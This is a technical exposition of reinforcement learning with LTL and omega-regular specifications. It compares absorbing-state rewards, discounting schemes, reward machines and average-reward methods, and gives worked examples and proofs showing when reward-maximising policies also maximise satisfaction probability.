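### Why any ζ works if almost-sure satisfaction is possible

Let N be the number of accepting transitions that a run takes in the original product, which may be infinite. In the new product, the run escapes t with probability ζᴺ, or zero if N is infinite. For every policy σ, including those with infinite memory, this gives

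J(σ) = 1 − E[ζᴺ | σ] = P(sat) + Σ Pr[N = n | σ] · (1 − ζⁿ),

where the sum is over all finite n and P(sat) is the probability that the product accepts. J is therefore never below P(sat), and the excess comes from runs that take some accepting transitions and then fail.

If J = 1, the expected value of ζᴺ is zero. Since ζᴺ is positive for every finite N, N must be infinite almost surely, so P(sat) = 1. Conversely, P(sat) = 1 implies J = 1. So if some policy satisfies the specification almost surely, the maximum of J is 1, and every policy that achieves it satisfies the specification almost surely. This holds for every ζ between 0 and 1. The automaton must be good for MDPs, as suitable limit-deterministic automata are, so that the product has an almost-surely satisfying policy whenever the original MDP does.

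Hahn and colleagues prove the result for positional policies by looking at recurrent classes. Their construction scales down the original transition probabilities but keeps them all positive, so the agent can still reach any rejecting class that it could reach before. If the agent reaches t with certainty, then no rejecting class was reachable originally.

### The threshold when no policy is certain to succeed

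Suppose an agent can choose between two routes. The first takes 20 accepting transitions and then ends in a state where it can never take another. It has P(sat) = 0 but J = 1 − ζ²⁰:

| ζ | J of the failing route |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 |

The second route satisfies the specification with probability 1/2, and otherwise fails without taking any accepting transition, so J = 1/2 for every ζ. With ζ = 0.9, the agent prefers the first route, which always fails. It prefers the second route only if ζ²⁰ > 1/2, which requires ζ > 0.966. If the second route succeeded with probability 0.01, ζ would have to be above 0.9995.

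Hahn and colleagues prove that every finite MDP has a threshold of this kind. Under a positional policy, let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters a recurrent class. A failing run takes all its accepting transitions in this period. Since 1 − ζⁿ is at most n(1 − ζ), it follows that

P(sat) ≤ J ≤ P(sat) + (1 − ζ) f.

Let δ be the gap between the highest P(sat) of any positional policy and the next highest value, and let f_max be the largest f. If (1 − ζ) f_max < δ, a policy with a lower P(sat) cannot make up the gap, so every positional policy that maximises J also maximises P(sat). For the two routes, f_max = 20 and δ = 1/2, so the condition requires ζ > 0.975, a slightly higher bound than necessary.

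Both f_max and δ depend on the transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't know. A rare failure can make f_max enormous. Suppose the slow loop again leads to the flooded room with probability one in a million per lap, so that slow has P(sat) = 0 and fast is the best policy. If each lap passes the checkpoint before the dangerous state, the J of slow satisfies

J = (1 − ζ) + ζ (1 − 10⁻⁶) J.

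With ζ = 0.9999, the solution is J ≈ 0.99, almost twice the value for fast. Ranking the two policies correctly requires ζ above about 0.999999. If the failure were even rarer, ζ would have to be even closer to 1, so no single ζ works for all MDPs.

### Learning experiments

Hahn and colleagues tested the construction with Q-learning in the Mungojerrie tool. Q-learning keeps an estimate of future reward for each state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for that step's state and action towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate at the next state.

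The 21 test models had between 3 and 122 states, with automata of up to 25 states. The models included both counterexamples to the Rabin reward and two models from the paper by Sadigh and colleagues. The highest possible P(sat) was 1 in 19 of the models, and 0.5 and 0.823 in the other two. A model checker with full access to each MDP confirmed the probabilities the program had learned.

The estimates alone do not determine a good policy. If one action in a state loops through an accepting transition and another loops without passing through one, both have value 1, because the agent can take the useless loop and still choose the other action later. An agent that always chose the useless loop would never reach t, so Mungojerrie chooses at random among all actions with the highest estimate.

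The model called "deferred" tests how well learning separates early accepting transitions from lasting ones. Action a leads through a chain of accepting transitions into a rejecting component. Action b leads through a chain with no accepting transitions into an accepting component. The model has no other decisions, so a has P(sat) = 0 and b has P(sat) = 1. By the proof above, b has the higher J for every ζ.

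Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning five times for each value of ζ, with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps per run. At low values, the program did not distinguish between the actions and mixed them equally, so P(sat) was 0.5. As ζ increased, P(sat) jumped to 1, but the estimate for a reached its correct P(sat) of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

The failure at low ζ comes from limited numerical precision. With ζ = 0.5, for example, a chain of 20 accepting transitions has J = 1 − 0.5²⁰, which is less than a millionth below the value of a correct policy. The guarantee for every ζ covers only policies that maximise J exactly, so a policy with J = 0.999999 may still fail on every run.

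A high ζ has a drawback too, because the agent takes 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions on average before it reaches t. With ζ = 0.9999, even an agent that takes an accepting transition at every step reaches t within 80 steps in fewer than 1% of episodes.

### Paying at every accepting transition

In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) solve the problem of late rewards by giving a reward of 1 for every accepting transition instead of a single reward at the end. Each accepting transition still ends the episode with probability 1 − ζ, so the probability of reaching t equals (1 − ζ) times the expected total reward. The new reward therefore ranks all policies as before, with the same threshold for ζ. At ζ = 0.99, the checkpoint robot's expected total reward is 100 for slow and 50 for fast, and it receives its first reward as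 soon as it passes a checkpoint.

We can also leave out the coin toss and give a reward of 1 for the first accepting transition, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third, and so on. The expected total is the same, because ζⁱ is the probability that the episode would have continued past the first i accepting transitions. The agent discounts only when it earns a reward, so the number of steps between rewards doesn't matter.

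Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, use the same discounting, but with accepting states instead of transitions. They also give a bound for discount factors below the threshold. Let O be the largest expected number of accepting visits, under any policy, on runs that fail. The policy that maximises the reward has a P(sat) within 2 log(1/ζ) · O of the best possible value. The factor 2 is unnecessary because the scaled reward never underestimates P(sat).

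With O = 20 and ζ = 0.9999, the bound is about 0.004. For the loop that floods once in a million laps, O is about a million and the bound is above 1, so it is uninformative. If the class of policies is infinite, O can be infinite. Voloshin and colleagues point out that some failing policies are then indistinguishable from successful ones for any practical length of time.

Voloshin and colleagues' learning method also reuses experience. The program is given the automaton's rules, so after observing one step in the environment it can compute the result for every automaton state. An agent that must alternate between a red and a yellow zone can thus learn to reach red from data it collected while looking for yellow. This sped up learning in all the test environments except a driving simulator. In the environments with continuous states, they judged the final policies by their visible behaviour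 because they could not compute P(sat) there.

### Discounting the other steps as well

If the steps between rewards have no discount, Q-learning can get stuck on wrong values. In the flooded room, the reward is zero and the next state is the same room, so the estimate never changes from its initial value. If that value is 1, the fast route looks as good as the slow loop.

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) avoids this with two discount factors below 1. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts the future by γ_B. All other states give no reward and discount by γ. The estimate for the flooded room now has to equal γ times itself, so it must be zero.

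The second discount factor brings back some of the effect of frequency. For a loop of k states with one checkpoint, the value at the checkpoint is

(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γᵏ⁻¹).

In their experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues use γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, which gives the robot's ten-state loop a value of 0.991. If both factors were 0.99, this would be ordinary discounting, which gave the loop a value of only 0.105. So 1 − γ has to shrink faster than 1 − γ_B as γ approaches 1. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of every state then converges to its satisfaction probability, and that every optimal policy maximises P(sat) once γ is above some threshold.

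Unlike ζ, γ has a threshold even when almost-sure satisfaction is possible. With the values from the experiments, a loop of 2,000 states has a value of only about a third, so the robot would again choose the fast route, despite its 50% risk.

In one test, a robot on a grid had to reach a safe cell and stay there without entering an unsafe one. It moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped sideways otherwise. After 100,000 episodes, it had learned to take a route that succeeded almost surely instead of the shortest path, on which it would have entered an unsafe cell with probability 0.2.

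### Several accepting sets

Some automata have several accepting sets and require a run to visit each of them infinitely often. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, track the sets that the agent has yet to visit in the current round, which they call the accepting frontier. Only visits to these sets give a reward. When the agent has visited them all, the frontier resets and a new round begins.

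Hasanbeig and colleagues claim that in a finite MDP, maximising this reward is asymptotically equivalent to maximising P(sat). Bozkurt and colleagues argue that an earlier method by the same three authors can miss an almost-sure policy when the product has rejecting components. The reward's structure gives some reason for concern. With only one accepting set, the frontier resets after every visit, so every accepting visit gives the same reward. If all states also share a single discount factor close to 1, this is the reward that favoured the risky action in the example with green and blue cells.

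The agent may also need to know what is on the frontier, as does the robot that has to keep visiting two rooms. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) adds this information to the automaton as a list of bits, one for each accepting set. A bit becomes 1 when the agent visits its set, and once all the bits are 1, they reset to 0. The extended automaton accepts the same words as the original, and a positional policy on the new product can use the bits.

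### Rewards that grow with the number of visits

Early accepting transitions can mislead an agent for a long time if they are easy to find and the correct route is hard to find. In *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023) therefore count accepting visits up to a limit K and let the reward depend on the count n. The reward Rₙ can start small and grow, but never exceeds a bound U. An accepting visit also discounts the future by 1 − Rₙ, and all other steps discount it by γ. With K = 0 and a reward of U, this is the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = 1 − U.

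If we scale the rewards so that the highest possible total is 1, the schemes differ only in their discounts:

| Scheme | Discount at accepting steps | Discount at other steps | If P(sat) = 1 is possible | Otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hahn and colleagues; Voloshin and colleagues | ζ | none | any ζ | ζ close to 1 |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | γ_B | γ | γ close to 1 | both close to 1, γ much closer |
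| Shao and Kwiatkowska | 1 − Rₙ | γ | γ close to 1 | U small and γ close to 1 |

The bound on U in Shao and Kwiatkowska's proof sketch is not always small enough. The sketch gives U = 1/C as sufficient, where C is the expected number of accepting visits before a run enters a rejecting class. For the route that fails after 20 accepting transitions, C = 20 and U = 0.05. If every visit gives a reward of U, this route has a value of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, while the alternative that succeeds half the time has a value of at most 0.5. The condition (1 − ζ) f_max < δ means that the reward bound must also shrink with the gap δ between the best policies.

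They also suggest the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability as an upper bound on C. But suppose a policy tosses a fair coin until it gets ten heads in a row and then fails, and every toss is an accepting transition. This takes eleven states, so the suggested bound is 22, but the expected number of tosses is 2,046.

Shao and Kwiatkowska used U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, ran each method 100 times, and computed the exact P(sat) of the learned policies with a model checker. The first test had accepting states that were easy to reach but led to dead ends. Their method learned the best policy faster than the methods of Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al., while a frontier method by Hasanbeig et al. failed to converge. With U = 0.5 or γ = 0.9, their own method also failed. Stricter values, U = 0.01 or γ = 0.995, did no harm.

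On a slippery 8 × 8 grid, their best versions converged after about 150,000 steps, while the three earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. Much of this gain came from reusing each step for every automaton state, as Voloshin and colleagues do, since a version with this reuse but no counter did about as well. The same reuse would work with the earlier reward schemes.

Choosing the parameters is still a practical obstacle. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a doctoral thesis that includes the counter method, Shao (2025) criticises earlier methods with optimality guarantees because it is unclear how to set their parameters and they need too many samples.

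### One policy for many specifications

Newer work trains a single policy to follow many LTL specifications. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) describes the problem as learning over a distribution of LTL tasks. It represents each task by a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, as do *PlatoLTL* (2026) and *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026).

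*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* defines the general aim of reinforcement learning as maximising expected discounted reward with a single factor γ below 1. A single factor can undo the benefit of the absorbing state, because the discounted reward then depends on how long it takes to reach that state. For example, with ζ = γ = 0.99, the checkpoint robot's discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ is about 0.09 for slow and 0.25 for fast, even though slow is still certain to reach t.

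## Reward machines whose optimal policies maximise the satisfaction probability

The absorbing-state reward ranks policies correctly only if ζ is close enough to 1, and how close depends on transition probabilities that a learning agent doesn't know. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked whether we can avoid such a parameter. They define an optimality-preserving translation as a conversion of specifications into rewards under which every reward-maximising policy also maximises P(sat), whatever the transition probabilities. The conversion may use the MDP's states, actions and labels. They left open whether every LTL formula has such a translation into limit-average reward.

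*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows how to construct rewards whose optimal policies maximise the satisfaction probability, for all omega-regular specifications. It uses a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads the MDP's transitions (s, a, s′) and gives rewards that can depend on both the transition and the automaton's own state. The machine needs this memory because a reward based only on single transitions would be the same whether the car in the petrol-station example stays on the road before or after its visit.

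### Paying for time in an accepting component

Almost every run that satisfies a specification eventually stays in an accepting end component and takes all of its transitions infinitely often. We could therefore run the automaton inside the reward machine and give a reward of 1 for every step that starts in an accepting end component of the product. Long gaps between accepting transitions would then not lower the average reward.

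A policy can maximise this reward without satisfying the specification. Suppose an agent starts in s₀, where action b keeps it in s₀ and action a leads to s₁. From s₁, action a leads back to s₀. The specification is "visit s₁ infinitely often". The two states with all their actions form an accepting end component, so every step gives a reward of 1. An agent that always chooses b has J = 1, the highest possible value, but P(sat) = 0. This happens because the accepting component contains a smaller end component, s₀ with b, which is not accepting.

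### Components with one action per state

The translation therefore gives reward only for accepting end components that have exactly one action per state, which we call simple components. An agent that follows the actions of a simple component has no choices left, so the component is a recurrent class of a finite Markov chain, and the run almost surely takes every transition in it infinitely often. In the example, the only simple component consists of s₀ and s₁ with action a in both.

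If the automaton has a Rabin condition, every accepting end component contains a simple one. To find one, take a pair for which the component has a good transition and no bad one. In each state, choose an action that can take the good transition immediately or bring the run one step closer to it. Every recurrent class under these choices contains the good transition, so there is only one such class. It has one action per state and no bad transitions, so it is a simple component. The argument fails for Streett conditions. For example, the robot that has to keep visiting two rooms needs two different actions in the middle.

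Suppose for now that we know the support, though not the probabilities. We can then list simple components C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ that together cover every product state belonging to any simple component. If a covered state lies in several of them, the first one on the list determines its prescribed action. The machine's states are those of the automaton plus a sink ⊥. When the MDP takes a transition (s, a, s′), the machine follows these rules:

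| Machine state | Situation | Reward | Next machine state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q | (s, q) is not covered | 0 | the automaton's next state |
| q | (s, q) is covered and a is the prescribed action | 1 | the automaton's next state |
| q | (s, q) is covered and a is another action | 1 | ⊥ |
| ⊥ | any | 0 | ⊥ |

The deviating step still gives a reward of 1, but a single step doesn't affect the average. In the two-state example, an agent that always chooses a receives 1 on every step, while one that always chooses b receives 1 once and then nothing, so its J = 0.

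For the car that must visit the petrol station exactly once, the automaton counts visits as "none", "one" or "more". The only simple component is the road with count "one" and the action "stay". Here is a run in which the car makes one visit too many:

| Step | Machine state before the step | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| stay on the road | none | 0 |
| drive to the station | none | 0 |
| return | one | 0 |
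| stay on the road | one | 1 |
| stay on the road | one | 1 |
| drive to the station | one | 1 |
| return, and every later step | ⊥ | 0 |

A car that visits once and then stays on the road has J = 1, however late the visit comes, while a car that never visits or visits twice has J = 0.

For the checkpoint robot, the machine gives reward on all ten steps of the slow loop, not only on the step that reaches the checkpoint. So J = 1 for slow and J = 1/2 for fast, regardless of the loop's length.

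### Why the two maxima coincide

The proof compares J and P(sat) in two steps. The first shows that J(σ) ≤ P(sat) for every policy σ, including those with infinite memory. A run that never enters a covered state earns 0 reward. After entering one, a run earns 1 per step as long as it follows the prescribed actions, which keep it in covered states. If it deviates, it earns 0 from then on. Each run's average reward is therefore 0 or 1, and J is the probability that it is 1.

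A run with average 1 can move from one simple component only to another that comes earlier on the list, so it eventually settles in one of them. It then almost surely takes every transition of that component infinitely often, which satisfies the specification.

J can be smaller than P(sat). In the two-state example, an agent that chooses b once and a forever after has P(sat) = 1 but J = 0. The reward machine therefore does not rank all policies by their satisfaction probability, but it only needs to ensure that the policies that maximise J also maximise P(sat).

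The second step shows that it does. Any policy σ can be changed into a policy σ′ that follows the prescribed actions from the first covered state onwards. Every run of σ′ that reaches a covered state has average reward 1. Almost every satisfying run of σ reaches a covered state, because it uses all of an accepting end component, which contains a simple accepting end component. The two policies agree until they reach a covered state, so J(σ′) is at least the satisfaction probability of σ.

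The highest J therefore equals the highest P(sat). If σ maximises J, its P(sat) is at least J(σ), which equals the highest P(sat), so σ also maximises P(sat). In particular, almost-sure satisfaction is possible exactly when the highest J is 1, and every policy with J = 1 achieves it.

The inequality J ≤ P(sat) also covers nearly optimal policies. If J(σ) is within ε of its maximum, P(sat) is within ε of its own maximum. This is useful because exactly optimal policies may be hard to find, as *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* points out. The absorbing-state reward gives no such guarantee because its inequality is reversed.

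### Discovering the support during the run

If we don't know the support, we can't list the simple components in advance, so the machine keeps a record E of the product transitions that have occurred so far. For every possible E, the translation fixes a list of simple components and prescribed actions, computed as if E contained every product transition.

A state of the machine now consists of the automaton's state q, the record E and a flag. At the start, E is empty and the flag is up. The rules for a step from s are:

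- The reward is 1 if the flag is up and the list for E covers (s, q), and 0 otherwise.
- If the transition is new, the machine adds it to E and puts the flag up.
- If the transition is already in E, the machine lowers the flag when the agent deviates from the prescribed action in a covered state. Otherwise the flag stays as it was.

An agent can thus try every transition once without losing later rewards. For the petrol-station car, the first "stay" after the visit gives no reward because the transition is new, but every further "stay" gives a reward of 1. If the car then drives to the station again, the flag stays up because this transition is also new. The car still receives no reward afterwards, because no simple component has the count "more".

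The record E can stay incomplete for a long time. Suppose again that the slow loop leads to the flooded room with probability one in a million per lap. After the first lap, E contains the loop but not the leak, so the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the robot enters the flooded room, which takes about ten million steps on average. The machine then adds the leak to E and gives 0 from then on. So J = 0 for slow and 1/2 for fast, which is the correct order. Unlike the absorbing-state reward, the machine has no parameter to set, but for millions of steps the wrong policy receives more reward.

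The flag must be able to go up again because an agent may have good reason to leave a component that only looks closed. Suppose the leaky loop has a gate that opens with probability 1/2 at each attempt and leads to the absorbing checkpoint. After one lap, the robot tries the gate. A failed first attempt leaves the flag up because the transition is new. A second failure lowers it because the list for E still prescribes going round the loop. When the gate opens, that transition is also new, so the flag goes back up. If lowering the flag led to a permanent sink, the robot would lose all its future rewards for leaving a loop that would eventually have flooded it.

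Both steps of the proof carry over. E can grow only finitely many times, so it eventually stops changing, and each run's average is again 0 or 1. A run with average 1 ends up in a simple component of its final E. Since the run uses each action there infinitely often, the final E almost surely contains every transition that these actions can produce. The component is therefore a simple component of the true product, and the run satisfies the specification.

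For the second step, we change σ so that it follows the actions prescribed for the true support, starting from the first state it reaches in a true simple component. It has never acted in such a state before, so its next transition is new and sets the flag. From then on it takes only one action in each of these states, so no change to E makes the machine prescribe a different one. Once all the transitions of the component in which the policy settles have occurred, every step gives reward 1. We would need to know the support to write this policy down, but for the proof it is enough that the policy exists.

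### The size of the machine

When the support is known, the machine has one more state than the automaton. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* conjectures that this size is the smallest possible, up to such details. When the support is unknown, the machine needs separate states for each record E, and the number of records grows exponentially with the number of possible transitions.

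Even for the petrol-station car, two places, two actions, two possible next places and three counts give 24 conceivable product transitions, and therefore 2²⁴ possible records. Combined with the count and the flag, these give the machine about 100 million states instead of four, though most of them can never occur.

A program doesn't have to list these states, because it can store the current E and recompute the components whenever E grows. But if a learning method keeps a separate estimate for every machine state, each discovery leads to a new state, and the earlier estimates don't carry over.

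Computing the list can also take a long time, since it is unclear whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find simple components that cover all the required states. When the support is known, the same paper offers an alternative that takes polynomial time in the size of the MDP and the automaton: find the maximal accepting components and choose one simple component inside each. The only change to the proof is that the modified policy, after entering a maximal accepting component, must first reach the simple component chosen inside it.

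### Machines that read only labels

The machines above read the MDP's states and actions, so we need a new machine for each new set of them. A machine that reads only labels would be easier to reuse. Alur and colleagues show that such machines suffice for two of the four basic patterns. For "eventually c", the machine gives a reward of 0 per step until it reads c and 1 per step from then on. For "never b", it gives a reward of 1 per step until it reads b and 0 afterwards. In both cases J = P(sat) for every policy.

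The averaging is essential. Alur and colleagues also prove that discounted reward with a fixed factor does not work even for "eventually c", even if the reward can depend on the whole history. One policy may be certain to reach c but take arbitrarily long, while another reaches c at once with probability just below one. If the wait is long enough, discounting makes rewards after it almost worthless, so the second policy has the higher discounted reward.

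For "infinitely often c", no label-only machine works in all MDPs, even with average reward. For example, a machine could give reward 1 at each c and at each of the next 99 steps. Any loop of up to 100 steps with one checkpoint then has average reward J = 1. But in a loop of 1,000 steps with one checkpoint, J is only 0.1, so the robot would prefer a fast route that succeeds with probability 0.11. A machine with more memory has the same problem on longer loops.

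The general proof begins with the assumption that an arbitrary label-only machine works. If the machine reads only c's, it eventually repeats a cycle of its states, and the same is true if it reads no c's. An MDP can offer a choice between any two such cycles, so every cycle with only c's must have a higher average reward than every cycle without any. There are finitely many cycles, so the difference is always at least some ε > 0.

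Now let the machine enter a set of its states that it cannot leave, repeat a cycle without c many times, read a single c, return to the cycle and continue this way forever. The word it reads contains infinitely many c's, but if the cycle is repeated enough times between them, the average reward is at most ε/2 above that of the cycle. Consider an MDP with two actions. One produces this word with certainty. The other leads with probability p to a state where c holds forever, and otherwise to a dead end without c. For p < 1 close enough to 1, the second action has the higher J, although its P(sat) is only p.

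This does not contradict the translation, because the proof fixes the machine first and then chooses an MDP on which it fails. The translation starts from the MDP's states and actions, which its machine reads as input. The machine can therefore give reward in the 999 unlabelled states of a long loop and none in an empty corridor with no exit. A machine that reads only labels cannot distinguish the two. Alur and colleagues stated that their proof does not rule out machines that depend on the MDP's states and actions.

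The result also qualifies a claim in Shao's thesis that reward machines cannot express specifications over infinite sequences and are only as expressive as regular expressions. This is fair for machines that reward an agent for completing a finite task. With limit-average reward, however, a label-only machine can express "never b", which constrains the whole infinite run, and a machine that reads states can make the optimal policies correct for any omega-regular specification.

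### Resets with a penalty

The sink ⊥ complicates learning because the agent can never return from it to the other product states, and many average-reward learning methods require a communicating MDP. Even without a sink, the product of a communicating MDP and an automaton need not be communicating. Kazemi and colleagues give the example "eventually always a, or eventually always not a", where the automaton cannot switch to the other alternative after selecting one.

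Their reward machine is a Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs, with an extra action that resets it to its initial state. Each accepting transition earns a reward of 1, and each reset incurs a penalty M. If the MDP is communicating, so is its product with this automaton, because the agent can return to the MDP's initial state, reset the automaton and go anywhere from there. Resets are harmless for absolute liveness specifications because everything before the last reset is only a finite prefix.

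Suppose M is large enough that an optimal positional policy on the product resets only finitely often. All the policy's recurrent classes then have the same average reward, since the agent could otherwise move to a class with a higher average. If this average is positive, every recurrent class contains an accepting transition and P(sat) = 1. If it is zero, no policy can reach an accepting transition, and P(sat) = 0 under every policy.

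The required penalty again depends on the MDP. Suppose the specification is "eventually always a, and infinitely often c", and the agent can walk between two loops:

- The good loop has ten states, all labelled a and one of them also c. An agent that stays there satisfies the specification and has J = 0.1.
- The bad loop has 100 states, of which 99 have both labels and one has neither. An agent that goes round it forever violates the specification, but by resetting once per lap it earns (99 − M)/101.

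The good loop has the higher J only if M is above about 89. If the bad loop had 1,000 states, M would have to be about 900. Kazemi and colleagues prove that a sufficient M always exists, but their bound depends on how rarely a policy can reset, which the agent doesn't know.

Their guarantee also covers only positional policies on the product. For "eventually always a", an agent with infinite memory could leave the room labelled a and reset at ever longer intervals. The penalties then don't affect the average, so J = 1 even though every run violates the specification. The translation with the record E excludes this because the flag can go back up only finitely many times.

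*Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) extends finite-time guarantees for average-reward Q-learning to hierarchical reward machines. Its error bound falls roughly as 1/√k after k updates. The analysis requires the span of the estimates (the difference between the largest and the smallest) to contract over a fixed number of steps, which is possible only if the best average reward is the same from every state. The result therefore does not apply to a machine with a reachable sink where the reward is always 0 while other states can still get a reward of 1 per step.

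### Merging the end components

We can avoid the exponentially large machine by finding the end components before assigning rewards. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, do this for specifications of the form "visit a target set infinitely often". They identify the maximal end components from samples and merge each into a single state. In a merged state, the agent can take any action that leaves the component, or take a new action, "stay", that leads to an absorbing state. The absorbing state gives a reward of 1 per step if the component contains a target state, and 0 otherwise.

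A policy for the merged MDP gives a policy for the original one. Where the merged policy chooses "stay", the original policy picks at random among the component's own actions forever, so it almost surely visits every state in the component infinitely often. P(sat) therefore equals the average reward in the merged MDP. As in the construction of Hahn and colleagues, the reward comes from an absorbing state, but the agent now enters it by choice, so there is no ζ to set. The weak point is the first stage, because if the samples miss the one-in-a-million leak, "stay" looks safe in a loop that will eventually flood the robot, and nothing later in the run corrects the reward.

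Wagner and colleagues also use the merged MDP for problems with two target sets, where the agent maximises the probability of visiting one set infinitely often while keeping that probability for the other above a threshold. The absorbing states then record whether a component contains states from the first set, the second, both or neither.

Under such a constraint, every positional policy can be suboptimal. Suppose an agent can wait or leave, leaving leads to a goal or a pit with probability 1/2 each, and the probability of reaching the pit must be at most 0.1. The best policy makes one random choice at the start: it leaves with probability 0.2 and otherwise waits forever. If it repeated this choice at every step, it would almost surely leave eventually and would therefore reach the pit with probability 1/2.

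## Maximising average reward among policies that satisfy the specification

So far we have used the reward to encode the specification. Often the reward measures something else, such as deliveries made or energy saved, and the specification must hold regardless. We then want the highest J among the policies with P(sat) = 1.

*Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) defines such two-level problems for any two scores f and g. A policy solves the problem if it maximises f and has the highest g among the policies that maximise f. Here f is P(sat) and g is J.

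Policies with the same f can differ widely in g. In one example, a robot crosses a slippery grid with holes to reach a target. The model checker Storm found a policy with the highest possible probability of reaching the target, but it took 345 steps on average, while another policy with the same probability took 34.

### The cost of a visit

Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it waits in its room, and has to visit a checkpoint infinitely often. Going there takes one step and coming back takes another, both with reward 0. If the robot makes one visit every N steps, it waits for the other N − 2, so

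J = (N − 2)/N.

This is 0.8 for N = 10 and 0.98 for N = 100. The robot needs N ≥ 2/ε to get within ε of 1.

No finite-memory policy with P(sat) = 1 reaches J = 1, because its visits take up a positive share of the time. If the robot instead waits k steps before its k-th visit, or makes its visits at doubling times, the share of time they take up goes to zero, so J = 1. Kazemi and colleagues use essentially this example to show that the two-level problem can require infinite memory.

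A positional policy can maximise either criterion alone. Waiting forever gives J = 1 but P(sat) = 0, and going back and forth without a pause gives P(sat) = 1 but J = 0. A randomised memoryless policy can still do well on both. If the robot leaves its room with probability p at each step, P(sat) = 1 and J = (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is again about 0.98 for p = 0.01.

### Average reward inside an accepting component

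In this example, the specification does not lower the best achievable average. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this holds for every accepting end component. Under their parity condition, a component is accepting if its smallest priority is even. Let v be the highest J that a policy can achieve without leaving the component. This value is the same from every state, because the policy can first go to any other state without affecting its long-run average.

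Their policy satisfies the parity condition almost surely and gives almost every run an average of at least v. It works in rounds, and round i has two stages:

1. Go to a state with the smallest priority. Call the number of steps this takes k.
2. Follow a positional policy that maximises J for at least i·k·W steps, where W is the largest absolute reward. Continue until the average of this stage is within 1/i of v with probability at least 1 − 1/i.

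The first stage takes up an ever smaller share of each round, and the average over round i is at least v − 3/i with probability at least 1 − 1/i. The proof has a small gap here, because the failure probabilities 1/i have an infinite sum, so the bound does not rule out infinitely many bad rounds. Using 1/i² instead rules them out, and making each round long compared with the start of the next prevents large dips in the running average between the ends of rounds.

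If we stop lengthening the second stage at some point, the policy needs only finite memory, and its average reward can be as close to v as we like.

Making visits rare does not help with states that the run may visit only finitely often. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) gives an example with two accepting components joined by a state of priority 1. The agent can go back and forth between the components, so together with the joining state they form one large end component. Its smallest priority is odd, so a policy that satisfies the specification must eventually stay in one of the two components. Suppose the best averages are 0.3 in one component and 0.6 in the other, while going back and forth earns 1 per step. Then the highest J is 1 without the specification and 0.6 with it.

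### Choosing where to settle

If we know the MDP, we can combine Chatterjee and Doyen's analysis of components with the deletion algorithm from earlier. We work in the product and first add a constant to all rewards to make them positive.

1. Delete all states from which no policy satisfies the specification almost surely, and all actions that can lead to them.
2. For each even priority, delete all states with a smaller priority for the moment, and find the maximal end components of the rest that contain this priority.
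3. Compute the best average reward inside each of these components.
4. In every state of such a component, add a "stay" action like that of Wagner and colleagues. Its absorbing state pays the component's best average at every step, and all other steps now pay 0. Maximise J in this new MDP.

A policy that maximises J in the last step almost surely chooses "stay" at some point, because after the deletions it can reach an accepting component with probability 1 from any state, and never choosing "stay" would earn nothing. We get a policy for the original problem by replacing "stay" with the policy that uses rounds, or with its finite-memory version if we accept a small loss. Each step takes polynomial time.

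Here is a small example in which the robot makes one choice at the start:

| Action | Where it leads | P(sat) | Best J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| left | an accepting component with average 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| middle | accepting components with averages 0.9 and 0.1, with probability 1/2 each | 1 | 0.5 |
| right | an accepting component with average 1 (probability 0.99) or a rejecting dead end that also pays 1 per step | 0.99 | 1 |

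Step 1 deletes "right", and the robot then chooses "middle".

Chatterjee and Doyen require almost every individual run to meet the parity condition and have an average reward of at least a threshold ν. With ν = 0.4, only "left" qualifies, because half of the runs under "middle" have an average of 0.1. Their algorithm keeps only the accepting components whose best average is at least ν. The maximum probability of meeting both conditions is then the maximum probability of reaching one of these components.

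### Memory and complexity

The memory a policy needs depends on details of the objective, even when the running time stays polynomial. Here "positional" means positional on the product, and every requirement must hold with probability one.

| Objective | Sufficient policies | Finding a policy or deciding if one exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| highest J, no specification | positional | polynomial time |
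| parity condition alone | positional | polynomial time |
| "never b" first, then highest J | positional | polynomial time |
| parity condition, and run average above ν | finite memory | polynomial time |
| parity condition, and run average at least ν | infinite memory in general | polynomial time |
| parity condition, or run average at least ν | positional | polynomial time |

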